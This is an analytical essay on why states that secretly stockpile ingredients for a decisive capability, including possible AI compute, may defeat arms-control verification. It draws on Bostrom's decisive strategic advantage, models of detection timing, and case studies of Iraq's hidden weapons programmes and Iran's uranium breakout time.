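# Why secretly amassed technologies for a decisive strategic advantage may be hard to monitor under a binding deal

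## How secret preparation can defeat a binding agreement

States sometimes promise one another not to build a weapon because each fears that a rival will get it first. That fear is part of the reason for the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and researchers now propose similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI). All of these agreements depend on verification, which means using monitoring and other evidence to judge whether a party is keeping the agreement. Verification can miss real violations or raise false alarms.

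Under most arms agreements, an undetected violation does limited damage, because a state that hides a few dozen tanks gains only those tanks. But if the forbidden capability would let its owner dominate everyone else, a single successful violation could be decisive. A government could sign the agreement, appear to comply, gather the ingredients in secret, and finish before anyone else noticed and responded. Governments have done parts of this before. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban, and Iraq worked towards a nuclear bomb in the 1980s while international inspectors visited the sites it had declared. Neither programme gave its owner dominance over its rivals.

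### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A project has this advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a stricter definition that also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely, and they doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible.

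Even the United States' monopoly on atomic bombs, the obvious historical candidate for a decisive strategic advantage, may not have been one. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, in which one participant suggested that the monopoly may have given the United States such an advantage. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the same thread that a decisive advantage would most plausibly come from a very fast change in capability, especially one that surprised most of the world. Secret preparation can supply the surprise even where progress is slow, because a state that reveals technologies it has amassed over years will seem to have advanced suddenly.

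Secrecy also weakens a common argument that nobody will get so far ahead, because other projects can hardly form a coalition against a lead they do not know about. The argument, which AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes and disputes, is that innovations spread through trade and theft, other projects stay only slightly behind, and coalitions form against the front-runner.

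Bostrom compared six strategic technologies of the twentieth century and found that the gap between the leading power and its nearest follower ranged from about one month, for human spaceflight, to 60 months, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The gap for the fission bomb was 49 months. He also gave an example in which a lead of a few months matters. In it, an AI project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project that reaches human level six months before its rival would then reach superintelligence three months before the rival's AI does most of the work of improving itself.

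Could the others see such a project coming? Bostrom thought it fairly easy to follow the best-funded projects and much harder to prevent all work everywhere. Projects that need a lot of physical equipment are easier to watch. A project designed for secrecy from the outset could pass as ordinary software development, and only skilled people reading its code would find out what it was for, so monitors could examine only a few suspects that closely. (He was writing when AI research seemed to need little more than a personal computer. The largest AI systems now need data centres with the power supply of a city, which changes what there is to hide.)

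Bostrom's preferred remedy was collaboration, but secrecy gets in the way of that too. A country might stay out of a joint project for fear that its partners would use the shared insights in covert national projects. Yet he saw pooling resources as a possible way around poor monitoring. If many countries did so, their project might well finish first, especially if any rival had to stay small, and therefore work more slowly, to escape notice. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, a later post from the same reading group, replied that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI is easy to improve quickly. A highly secretive international effort makes less sense if progress is slow and incremental. The same doubt applies to a secret violator, who would have to stay hidden throughout the work.

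### What "binding" means between states

A treaty legally obliges its parties to carry it out in good faith, but no police force enforces that duty when a great power breaches it. The law mainly offers the injured party release from its own obligations. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end or suspend the treaty. The article (as reprinted by AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization) defines a material breach as unlawfully repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty among many states, a party may also suspend its own obligations towards all the others if one state's breach "radically changes the position of every party", and disarmament treaties are the standard example.

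Once a state violates the agreement, the other states may build what they had promised not to build. That is a serious threat to a violator who is slightly ahead and would rather not race, but it means very little to one who has already finished building the technology. Bostrom likewise argued that the threat of withdrawal may not deter a violator who expects to gain so much that the others' response will no longer matter.

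An outside body could enforce the agreement, but it would need enough force to overrule the strongest states. Bostrom observed that such a body would amount to a world authority. In 1946 the United States proposed something close to this, the Baruch Plan. An international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and refused.

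The remaining reason to keep an agreement is reputation, since a state wants others to believe its future promises. Patell and Guest examine how far this could support an American promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, and their answer also applies to treaties. A state that breaks its word normally suffers for it later, but only if others remember and can still punish it. A decisive advantage would remove their ability to do so. Patell and Guest add that even a sincere promise can fail, because governments change and because great power may alter what a government wants.

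A binding agreement defines what counts as a violation, so the other parties know what to look for and have agreed grounds for acting if they find it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted such an agreement for AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the parties would promise not to develop superintelligence and not to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. To that end, the draft limits compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which it measures in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training runs above 10^22 FLOP would require monitoring, and those above 10^24 would be prohibited, as would further training of an existing model above 10^23. Inspectors can check these limits in data centres they know about, but secret data centres are harder to check.

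### Breakout and covert build-up

A state can get from permitted activity to a forbidden capability through a breakout or a covert build-up. In a breakout, it expels the inspectors, or simply starts using permitted equipment for the forbidden purpose, and relies on finishing before the other parties can respond. Those parties learn of the violation immediately or very soon. In a covert build-up, the state appears to comply while it secretly gathers the ingredients, often at an undeclared site, meaning a facility that it should have reported to inspectors but did not. Many of the ingredients may be dual-use (useful for both permitted and forbidden purposes), so even a purchase made openly is weak evidence of a violation.

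A breakout and a covert build-up call for different defences. Negotiators can guard against a breakout by limiting what each side openly holds, so that a breakout would take long enough for the other side to respond. Those limits do nothing against a covert build-up, so monitors also have to search for undeclared holdings. For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to check compliance, groups the search for covert projects separately from the monitoring of declared organisations and declared chips.

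A careful violator would combine the two, hiding as much of the work as possible and then dashing through whatever it cannot hide.

### The timing condition

Three lengths of time decide whether the others can stop a violation. The detection delay runs from the start of the violation to the point at which they are confident enough to act. The response time is what they then need to choose a countermeasure and make it work. The time to advantage is how long the violator needs, counted here from the same start, to obtain a usable forbidden capability. An agreement can stop a violator only if

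detection delay + response time < time to advantage.

American officials used this test in the Cold War. In December 1987 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, defended the new treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, in a speech preserved in the same file as the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time to respond. He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere, but argued that it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being detected, and that without those activities the missiles would not be a significant force. The preface to *Verification*, a 1985 book by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, likewise says that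 total certainty is impossible, so one has to ask what scale of evasion would matter militarily.

For a decisive capability the answer may be a single success, and then everything turns on the clock. Suppose a violator needs 100 units of some ingredient and can make five a month. The time to advantage is

(quantity needed − secret stock) ÷ production rate.

Suppose a violator needs 100 units of a technology to gain a decisive advantage and can make 5 a month. With no secret stock, it needs 20 months. If detection and response together take 10 months, the others act with 10 months to spare. But if the violator already has 60 hidden units when it begins the final dash, it needs only 40 more, which take 8 months, and the others respond two months too late even though their monitoring is no worse. Each hidden unit saves the violator about six days, so any hoard of more than 50 units is enough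 to beat the response.

A hoard helps a violator only if it was collected in a way that monitors were worse at seeing. The hidden 60 units also took time to make. At five a month they took a year, so the violator spent 20 months in total either way, and monitors who would have noticed the production in one case ought to have noticed it in the other. But the hoard might date from before the agreement, when nobody was counting. The violator might also have skimmed it from permitted production, or made it so slowly that no month looked unusual. Once in a warehouse, it may give off few signs. AI chips could be such a hoard. *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly limit AI, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% could be a secret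 stock.

The formula also leaves out the work that remains after the full quantity has been amassed, such as assembly, testing and training. Nitze was confident only because, for missiles, that work is slow and happens outdoors. When the work is quick and can be done inside a building, almost everything depends on the size of the stock.

The production rate can also change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its version of the timing condition, detection delay plus response time must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up in secret, unless the pause is due to end sooner. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause. But both countries keep installing computers for permitted uses, so a secret effort that began later would have more computers to use. Catching up would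 take 8.6 months after one year of honest compliance and 5.7 months after two. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a violation therefore meets the condition on the first day but not a year later, even though nobody has cheated and the gap in capability has not changed.

These figures describe an invented scenario, and they depend on what counts as winning. Gan treats the leader as having lost once it is overtaken. But in the same model, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats is overtaken and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, because it does research much faster once it restarts. Since a violator can be ahead without being decisively ahead, the time to advantage should be measured to the point where its lead becomes decisive.

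### How the chance of discovery adds up

Monitors may find a secret programme in its first month or still be looking after five years, so it makes more sense to estimate how likely a programme is to stay hidden for a given time than to assume a fixed detection delay. If the chance of discovery each month is *p*, independent of other months, the chance of staying hidden for *n* months is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5% monthly chance of discovery, a programme stays hidden for 18 months about 40% of the time. With a 10% chance, it does so about 15% of the time.

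Monitors also have to discover the violation early enough to leave time for a response. If the response takes four months, they must discover the violator who needs 20 months within the first 16. With a 5% chance of discovery each month, they do so about 56% of the time. If the same violator starts with its 60 hidden units, monitors have only four months, and their chance of discovering it in time drops to about 19%.

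The value of 19% depends on whether the aim is to deter cheating or to prevent it. Gan assumes the same kind of constant discovery rate and works out what rate would deter a state tempted to cheat. With the payoffs in the example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough, because a state that is caught ends up in a damaging race and loses the benefits of the pause. But a state that cheats anyway still gets away with it 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take almost eight times as much monitoring, which is over four times the most the two countries would accept in the same example. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the exact percentages carry little weight. Under most other choices of numbers, though, preventing cheating would still take more monitoring than deterring it, and for a decisive capability the 68% chance of getting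 away with cheating is the more worrying figure.

The chances of discovery in different months are linked, which usually helps the violator. If searchers have missed a programme for a year, they are probably bad at finding it. Perhaps they are watching the wrong province or the wrong kind of building, and will make the same mistake next month. Suppose half of all secret programmes run a 10% risk of discovery each month and the other half run none. The average risk in the first month is still 5%, but about 58% of programmes stay hidden for 18 months, compared with 40% if every programme ran an independent 5% risk each month.

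However, the monthly risk of detection may rise as the work goes on, because a growing programme employs more people who might talk, and clues that mean nothing separately can make sense together. The risk may also jump at particular steps, such as a large purchase or a test.

Technology also affects whether a secret programme is detected. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the chance that a secret nuclear programme goes unnoticed, based on the balance between the technologies for finding and hiding it. When the two are evenly matched, the chance of detection is 50%. To set how sharply that chance changes as the balance shifts, the paper uses the roughly 90% chance of detection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, aims for when a state diverts a significant amount of nuclear material. It infers that inspectors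 would miss about one in ten undeclared enrichment programmes. That estimate seems optimistic, because noticing that material is missing from a store inspectors have already measured is much easier than finding an undeclared plant.

All these calculations treat discovery as a single event that everyone believes. Real monitors get ambiguous evidence, such as a satellite photograph of a building or testimony from a defector with a grudge. They can act early on weak evidence and risk a false alarm, or wait for proof and lengthen the detection delay.

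### Four questions to put to each case

The argument that secret preparation can defeat a binding agreement needs four premises, and it fails in any case where one of them is false. As questions they are:

1. Would the forbidden capability really be decisive, or only useful?
2. Can a state hide enough of the ingredients to matter?
3. Would the others detect the work late, counting the time they need to become sure?
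4. Once sure, would they still respond too late?

A capability strong enough to dominate the world will usually take a great deal of material, energy and skilled labour, which are what monitors find most easily. A stockpile small enough to fit in a warehouse is seldom decisive. The argument that secret preparation can defeat an agreement is strongest where this pattern does not hold, either because the ingredients have ordinary uses, so that a large stock looks innocent, or because the last step from ingredients to finished capability is quick.

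Patell and Guest point out that governments may take extreme preventive action against a rival whose technology they fear, even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible. A false alarm about a rival's technology could therefore do as much harm as a missed violation.

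## Iraq: a programme missed before 1991 and one wrongly suspected in 2003

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year and missed a nuclear weapons programme that employed thousands of people. In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war with Iraq over weapons it no longer had. The first mistake contributed to the second, because governments that remembered it were slow to believe inspectors who found nothing.

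Iraq joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1969. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material.

### The secret enrichment programme

In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraqi officials later said the attack had led them to start a secret programme to enrich uranium, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992). Davis and Kay had both served on the teams that inspected Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

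Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and bomb designers want about 90%. From 1982 Iraqi scientists explored several ways of raising the share but put most of their effort into electromagnetic separation. A machine called a calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms and sends it through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply, so they land in a separate collector. Each machine separates very little, so a plant needs dozens of them and a great deal of electricity. American scientists used calutrons in the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the first atomic bombs, and then abandoned them for another method.

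Davis and Kay estimated that the whole nuclear programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and that its equipment and staff cost perhaps $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991. The main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, would have cost $2–3 billion and held 70 large separators. Iraq was building a duplicate at Ash Sharqat. At full design output, Tarmiya would have made 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. That would have changed the regional balance of power but would hardly have given Iraq a decisive strategic advantage.

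When the war began in January 1991, eight separators were running and 17 more were being assembled. Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%, which is too low for a bomb. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for one. That estimate may be too short, because Iraq had been installing about one separator a month and at that pace would not have filled the hall until late 1995. At least one of the eight was also running only 15–25% of the time, instead of the planned 55%. But even if Iraq needed five more years, it had already worked for nine years without being caught.

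### Why the inspectors missed it

Iraq developed its calutrons at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited before the 1991 war to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne, who led one of the post-war inspection teams, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these took up "not much more than a quarter of the site". Demetrius Perricos, the chief inspector on the first of those teams, was interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from PNNL, an American government laboratory. He said that on the earlier visits Iraqi escorts had taken inspectors to only two or three facilities, and that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built to protect against air attack, hid what lay behind them.

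The inspectors' job was to account for the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Their accounts balanced because Iraq supplied its secret programme with uranium it had not declared. Thorne put the undeclared uranium at nearly 400 tonnes, some imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some recovered in Iraq as a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. An undeclared building a short walk from a declared one could therefore be as safe from inspection as one in the desert.

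The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never done so. Davis and Kay found no record of any NPT member requesting one in Iraq or supplying information that would have justified it. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, blamed the assumption, shared by almost everyone at the time, that states which had signed the treaty would keep to it.

National intelligence agencies might have filled the gap, but neither they nor independent experts were looking for calutrons. Iraq's planners decided against gaseous diffusion, which had replaced calutrons in the United States, partly because the necessary purchases would attract attention. Calutrons needed vacuum parts, machine tools and electronics that any research laboratory could buy without a licence. For the magnets, Iraq's state electricity company ordered iron castings from a European foundry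 in a rough shape chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi workshops machined them into their final shape. Modern computer controls also made calutrons more productive than foreign experts had assumed.

Iraq's choice of an obsolete method only partly explains why its programme was missed. Iraq was also working on centrifuges, which specialists did watch for, and it bought large amounts of controlled steel and carbon-fibre rotors from Western suppliers. Some of the machine tools came with fittings that were obviously useful for making centrifuges. Davis and Kay suggested that American sympathy for Iraq in its war with Iran may have made these purchases easier. If so, some of the evidence was available but nobody wanted to pursue it.

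### How the war exposed it

The discovery began partly by luck. Allied planners had listed Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile plant, and early in the war an aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of Iraqis carrying equipment out, so the allies bombed the site heavily, along with the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat, though they still did not know what the buildings were for.

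In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq, as a condition of the ceasefire, to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), took charge of the rest. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in nuclear weapons. The first nuclear team arrived in May and found that Iraqis had stripped the wrecked buildings and scattered rubble to cover the traces. But they could not hide the electricity supply at Tarmiya, where a supposed transformer factory had its own 175-megawatt substation, far more than it would have needed. After the team returned with photographs, a veteran of the Manhattan Project sorted them into two piles and recognised the two stages of the old American calutron plant.

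At about the same time, an Iraqi engineer fled the country and described a huge calutron project, and aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs, which were parts of the magnets, near Tuwaitha just after the first team had left. On 23 June guards kept inspectors out of a military camp where Iraq had moved the equipment, and when the inspectors got in three days later the camp was empty. So on 28 June they turned up unannounced at another camp, near Fallujah. The guards refused them entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Their colleagues drove round the camp and photographed the magnets on the trucks while Iraqi security men shot at them.

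Iraq declared its enrichment programme on 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection team arrived. It kept denying any work on a bomb until October. By then inspectors had seized design documents in Baghdad, and Iraq had held them in a car park for four days because they refused to hand the documents back. Some of the documents came from a building across the street from hotels that inspection teams had been using for months.

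These weeks are weak evidence of how fast monitors could catch a cheat in ordinary times, because Iraq had just lost a war, was under sanctions, and had been forced to accept inspections of any site. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, nobody would have had the power to inspect any site, and the programme might have gone undetected until Iraq had a bomb.

### Counting growth medium

The biological programme was much harder to find, even with those powers, and it had no equivalent of Tarmiya's substation. Iraq began producing botulinum toxin in 1988 with eight workers and one 450-litre fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria. Such tanks are also common in breweries and vaccine plants. For four years after the war, Iraqi officials insisted that the programme had consisted only of defensive research by ten people.

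UNSCOM discredited Iraq's account largely by comparing the country's imports of growth medium with its hospitals' needs. Growth medium is the nutrient mixture that bacteria feed on. It is needed to produce bacteria in bulk, and hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections. UNSCOM's figures, published in April 1995 (United Nations, 1995), showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, supposedly for hospitals that used less than 200 kg a year. That was enough for about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

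The details made an innocent mistake even less likely. Hospitals buy medium in packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils once opened, but these imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. The imports did not include the types that hospitals use most, though they were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin. Inspectors found only 22 tonnes. Iraq said that the other 17 had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it along with the paperwork. Iraq's hospitals would have used at most 1.4 tonnes from 1988 to 1994, even if they had used only this stock, which left more than 15 tonnes unexplained. Iraqi officials produced delivery documents and later admitted that they had "recreated" them.

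This kind of check works only if import figures are reliable and civilian demand is small enough for a surplus to stand out. A country with a large vaccine industry, or one that spread its purchases over twenty years, could have bought the same 39 tonnes without raising suspicion. Inspectors also could not tell from the sums what Iraq had made with the missing medium or where it was. The United Nations (1999) later reported that UNSCOM could not draw up an overall balance for the biological programme because it had no firm basis for either side of the account.

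Even so, the evidence convinced at least two members of the Security Council, who had begun to press for an end to trade sanctions, that Iraq was hiding a major programme, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for offensive use, but denied putting them into weapons.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan five weeks later. Iraq had already admitted that the biological programme existed, though people sometimes credit Kamel with exposing it. His defection led Iraq to disclose the weapons themselves, because officials hurried to reveal what they expected him to tell, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) recounts. On 17 August they admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later a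 general sent the inspectors to a farm, where a locked chicken house contained more than half a million pages of documents, most of them about the nuclear programme. By Iraq's revised account, one plant, Al Hakam, had produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990 alone.

Iraq also gave the IAEA details of an attempt to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel. Inspectors had been checking that fuel for years, so using it for a bomb would have been a breakout. Iraq could have drawn on expertise from its covert build-up to do this.

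### The Additional Protocol and its limits

After the IAEA missed Iraq's nuclear programme, its member states strengthened its inspections in stages. In 1991 and 1992 its governing board reaffirmed that the agency could make special inspections and agreed to give it more information. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, had argued that inspectors could not scour whole countries "in a blind search" (IAEA Bulletin, 1997). In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its existing agreement with the agency. A state that adopts it must declare much more about its nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors may also use more techniques and compare the declaration with open sources and other governments' intelligence.

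Baute thought that with such powers the IAEA would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This seems right, but a government that expected those inspections would presumably have put the work somewhere else, and inspectors would then have needed a clue to the location. The protocol does not allow them to search every warehouse in the country. Its text, reproduced in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically" and provides for access "on a selective basis".

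Small sites are therefore still a problem. Davis and Kay warned that a plant with about 1,000 centrifuges could make enough material for several bombs a year and would be fairly easy to hide. Bomb design is even easier to hide, because much of it needs only computers, paper and a few offices.

A state can also decline to sign an Additional Protocol. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed one and 129 had brought one into force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

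### The false alarm of 2003

Iraq made it very hard to prove later that it had disarmed. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its forbidden weapons and documents, although the ceasefire terms required it to hand them over. UNSCOM then had to work out how much Iraq had destroyed from scrap and from the word of officials who had already lied. To conceal that Iraq was making its own missile engines, for example, they said it had destroyed 89 missiles when the true number was 83. After UNSCOM had discovered a few such lies, any gap in Iraq's accounts could look like a hidden stockpile.

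Import records could mislead in the same way. In 1992 Davis and Kay suspected that Iraq was hiding a centrifuge plant because the materials it had imported were much more sophisticated than the centrifuges it had handed over. Iraq was hiding the location of its centrifuge development site, but inspectors never found a working production plant.

By the late 1990s the IAEA said it had a "technically coherent picture" of the nuclear programme. It had destroyed or removed the important equipment and all the weapon-usable material it knew of, and saw no sign that Iraq could still make more in useful amounts. But it warned, in reports collected in FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, that finding "no indication" of forbidden items did not prove that there were none. In a briefing attached to Annan's *Letter dated 3 December 1997 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (1997),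 an IAEA official asked whether Iraq had offered up the papers in the chicken house to keep something more valuable. The official told the Security Council that some uncertainty was inevitable and that how much to accept was a political judgement.

Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and stayed away for almost four years. Meanwhile, governments relied on satellite images, which could not establish what was happening inside buildings, and on defectors, some of whom embellished or invented their stories. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in November. On 7 March 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived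 nuclear programme but needed more time to finish. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

A clean inspection result should carry more weight the more likely inspectors were to find a programme if one existed. Suppose a government thought in 2002 that there was a 50% chance Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding such a programme, their failure to find one should have lowered the estimate to about 47%. If they had a 90% chance, it should have fallen to about 9%. Officials who remembered the 1980s had reason to think the IAEA's chances were low, which helps explain why its clean result carried so little weight. But the inspectors of the 1980s had seen only a quarter of one site, while those of 2003 could enter any building without notice and knew the programme's staff, suppliers and methods. Iraq was also under sanctions, and most of its old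 equipment was gone.

The doubters had a better case on biological weapons, since even with full access UNSCOM had needed four years and a lot of bookkeeping to get Iraq to admit it had a programme. Some doubt was reasonable, but it was unreasonable to treat each empty building as proof of hiding, because then no inspection could have changed anyone's mind.

After the invasion, more than 1,200 American and British experts searched the country as the Iraq Survey Group, led first by Kay and then by Charles Duelfer, another former UN inspector. Duelfer told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war (Kerr, 2004, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*). The suspicion about Saddam's intentions was closer to the truth. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the group's final report, he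 wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild the weapons afterwards.

Saddam had also encouraged the mistake. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), which summarises the findings, says Saddam deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq had weapons, to deter Iran. Iraq therefore had to convince the Security Council that the weapons were gone while keeping Iran unsure. Even the Survey Group, with free access to an occupied country for more than a year, could not entirely rule out leftover weapons. Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes Duelfer's view that a possibility remained, "though small".

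## Iran: enriched uranium and the time needed to make a bomb

American negotiators wanted the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to guarantee at least a year's warning, meaning that Iran would need at least that long to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it openly broke the agreement. Before the deal, American officials estimated this period, known as the breakout time, at two or three months. Iran made the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It was a political commitment, not a treaty, though the UN Security Council endorsed it.

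Few agreements have been designed as deliberately as the Iran nuclear deal around the time a violator would need to build the banned weapon. A first bomb would not have given Iran a decisive strategic advantage, however, because Iran would still have faced far larger American and Israeli arsenals.

### Significant quantities and timely detection

The IAEA has standards for how much missing material should cause alarm and how soon it should detect the loss. Its safeguards glossary defines the amount, called a significant quantity, as roughly that at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

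Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake the IAEA's significant quantities for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect plutonium stores about twice as often, and it is already short of money. The threshold therefore depends partly on what member states will pay for.

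How soon inspectors should detect diverted uranium depends on how fast a state could turn it into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for its pure compounds, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20%. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested the other components. It doesn't count the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

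The time allowed for detection should roughly match these conversion times, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) gives the goal for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as one month. A well-prepared state that took the material the day after an inspection could have the metal parts ready before the next one. Seals and cameras might reveal this sooner, but the other parties would still have only days or weeks to respond. They would have months with low-enriched uranium, so there is a strong case for stopping a state from accumulating more highly enriched uranium.

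### How the 2015 agreement bought a year

Like the time to advantage, breakout time is the work remaining divided by the rate of work, and the agreement limited both.

The speed at which Iran could enrich uranium depended on its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. Iran had installed about 19,000 and agreed to enrich with only 5,060 of an early, inefficient type for ten years. The amount of enrichment still needed for a bomb depended on the stockpile. For 15 years, Iran was to enrich no further than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas. That much gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, but only 7 or 8 kg of it is uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb would need by the IAEA's measure. Iran would therefore have had to make most of its bomb material from natural uranium, using about a quarter of the centrifuges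 it had installed.

The deal had to limit both Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. With a large stock of partly enriched uranium, even a few thousand centrifuges could have quickly produced enough material for a bomb, and 19,000 centrifuges could have made up for a small stock. The limit on centrifuges was due to loosen after ten years, so the year of warning would have shrunk even if Iran had kept every promise.

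The negotiators counted only the time Iran would need to enrich the uranium for a bomb, though building a usable weapon would then have taken further months, perhaps more than a year. This was sensible because, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* notes, the final work on a weapon is much harder to detect than enrichment.

The agreement broke down publicly. The United States left in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying with the limits. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019, and in April 2021 it started enriching to 60%, which inspectors confirmed within days. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in about 12 days. Iran's capacity was still growing in late 2024, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright,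 Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024).

The monitors saw each step of Iran's build-up, but no step was large enough to provoke a response that stopped the next one, and the warning time disappeared. Sanctions and negotiations failed to reverse the build-up, and four years passed between Iran's first 60% enriched uranium and the first large attack on its enrichment plants.

### Why 60% is nearly weapons grade

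Enriching uranium to 60% takes much more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach the 90% that bomb designers want, because most of that work goes into removing the uranium-238 that makes up nearly all of natural uranium.

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 60%, a plant has to remove all but about five of the 993, and to get from there to 90% it has to remove only about four more. The number of atoms removed is a rough guide to the effort, but the standard measure of enrichment work gives a similar result, with about 99% of the work finished at 60%. A plant that would need a year to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium could make it from 60% material in about four days, not counting the time needed to prepare the material. Even at 5%, well over half of the work is finished, which is why the 2015 agreement also capped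 the stock of power-station fuel.

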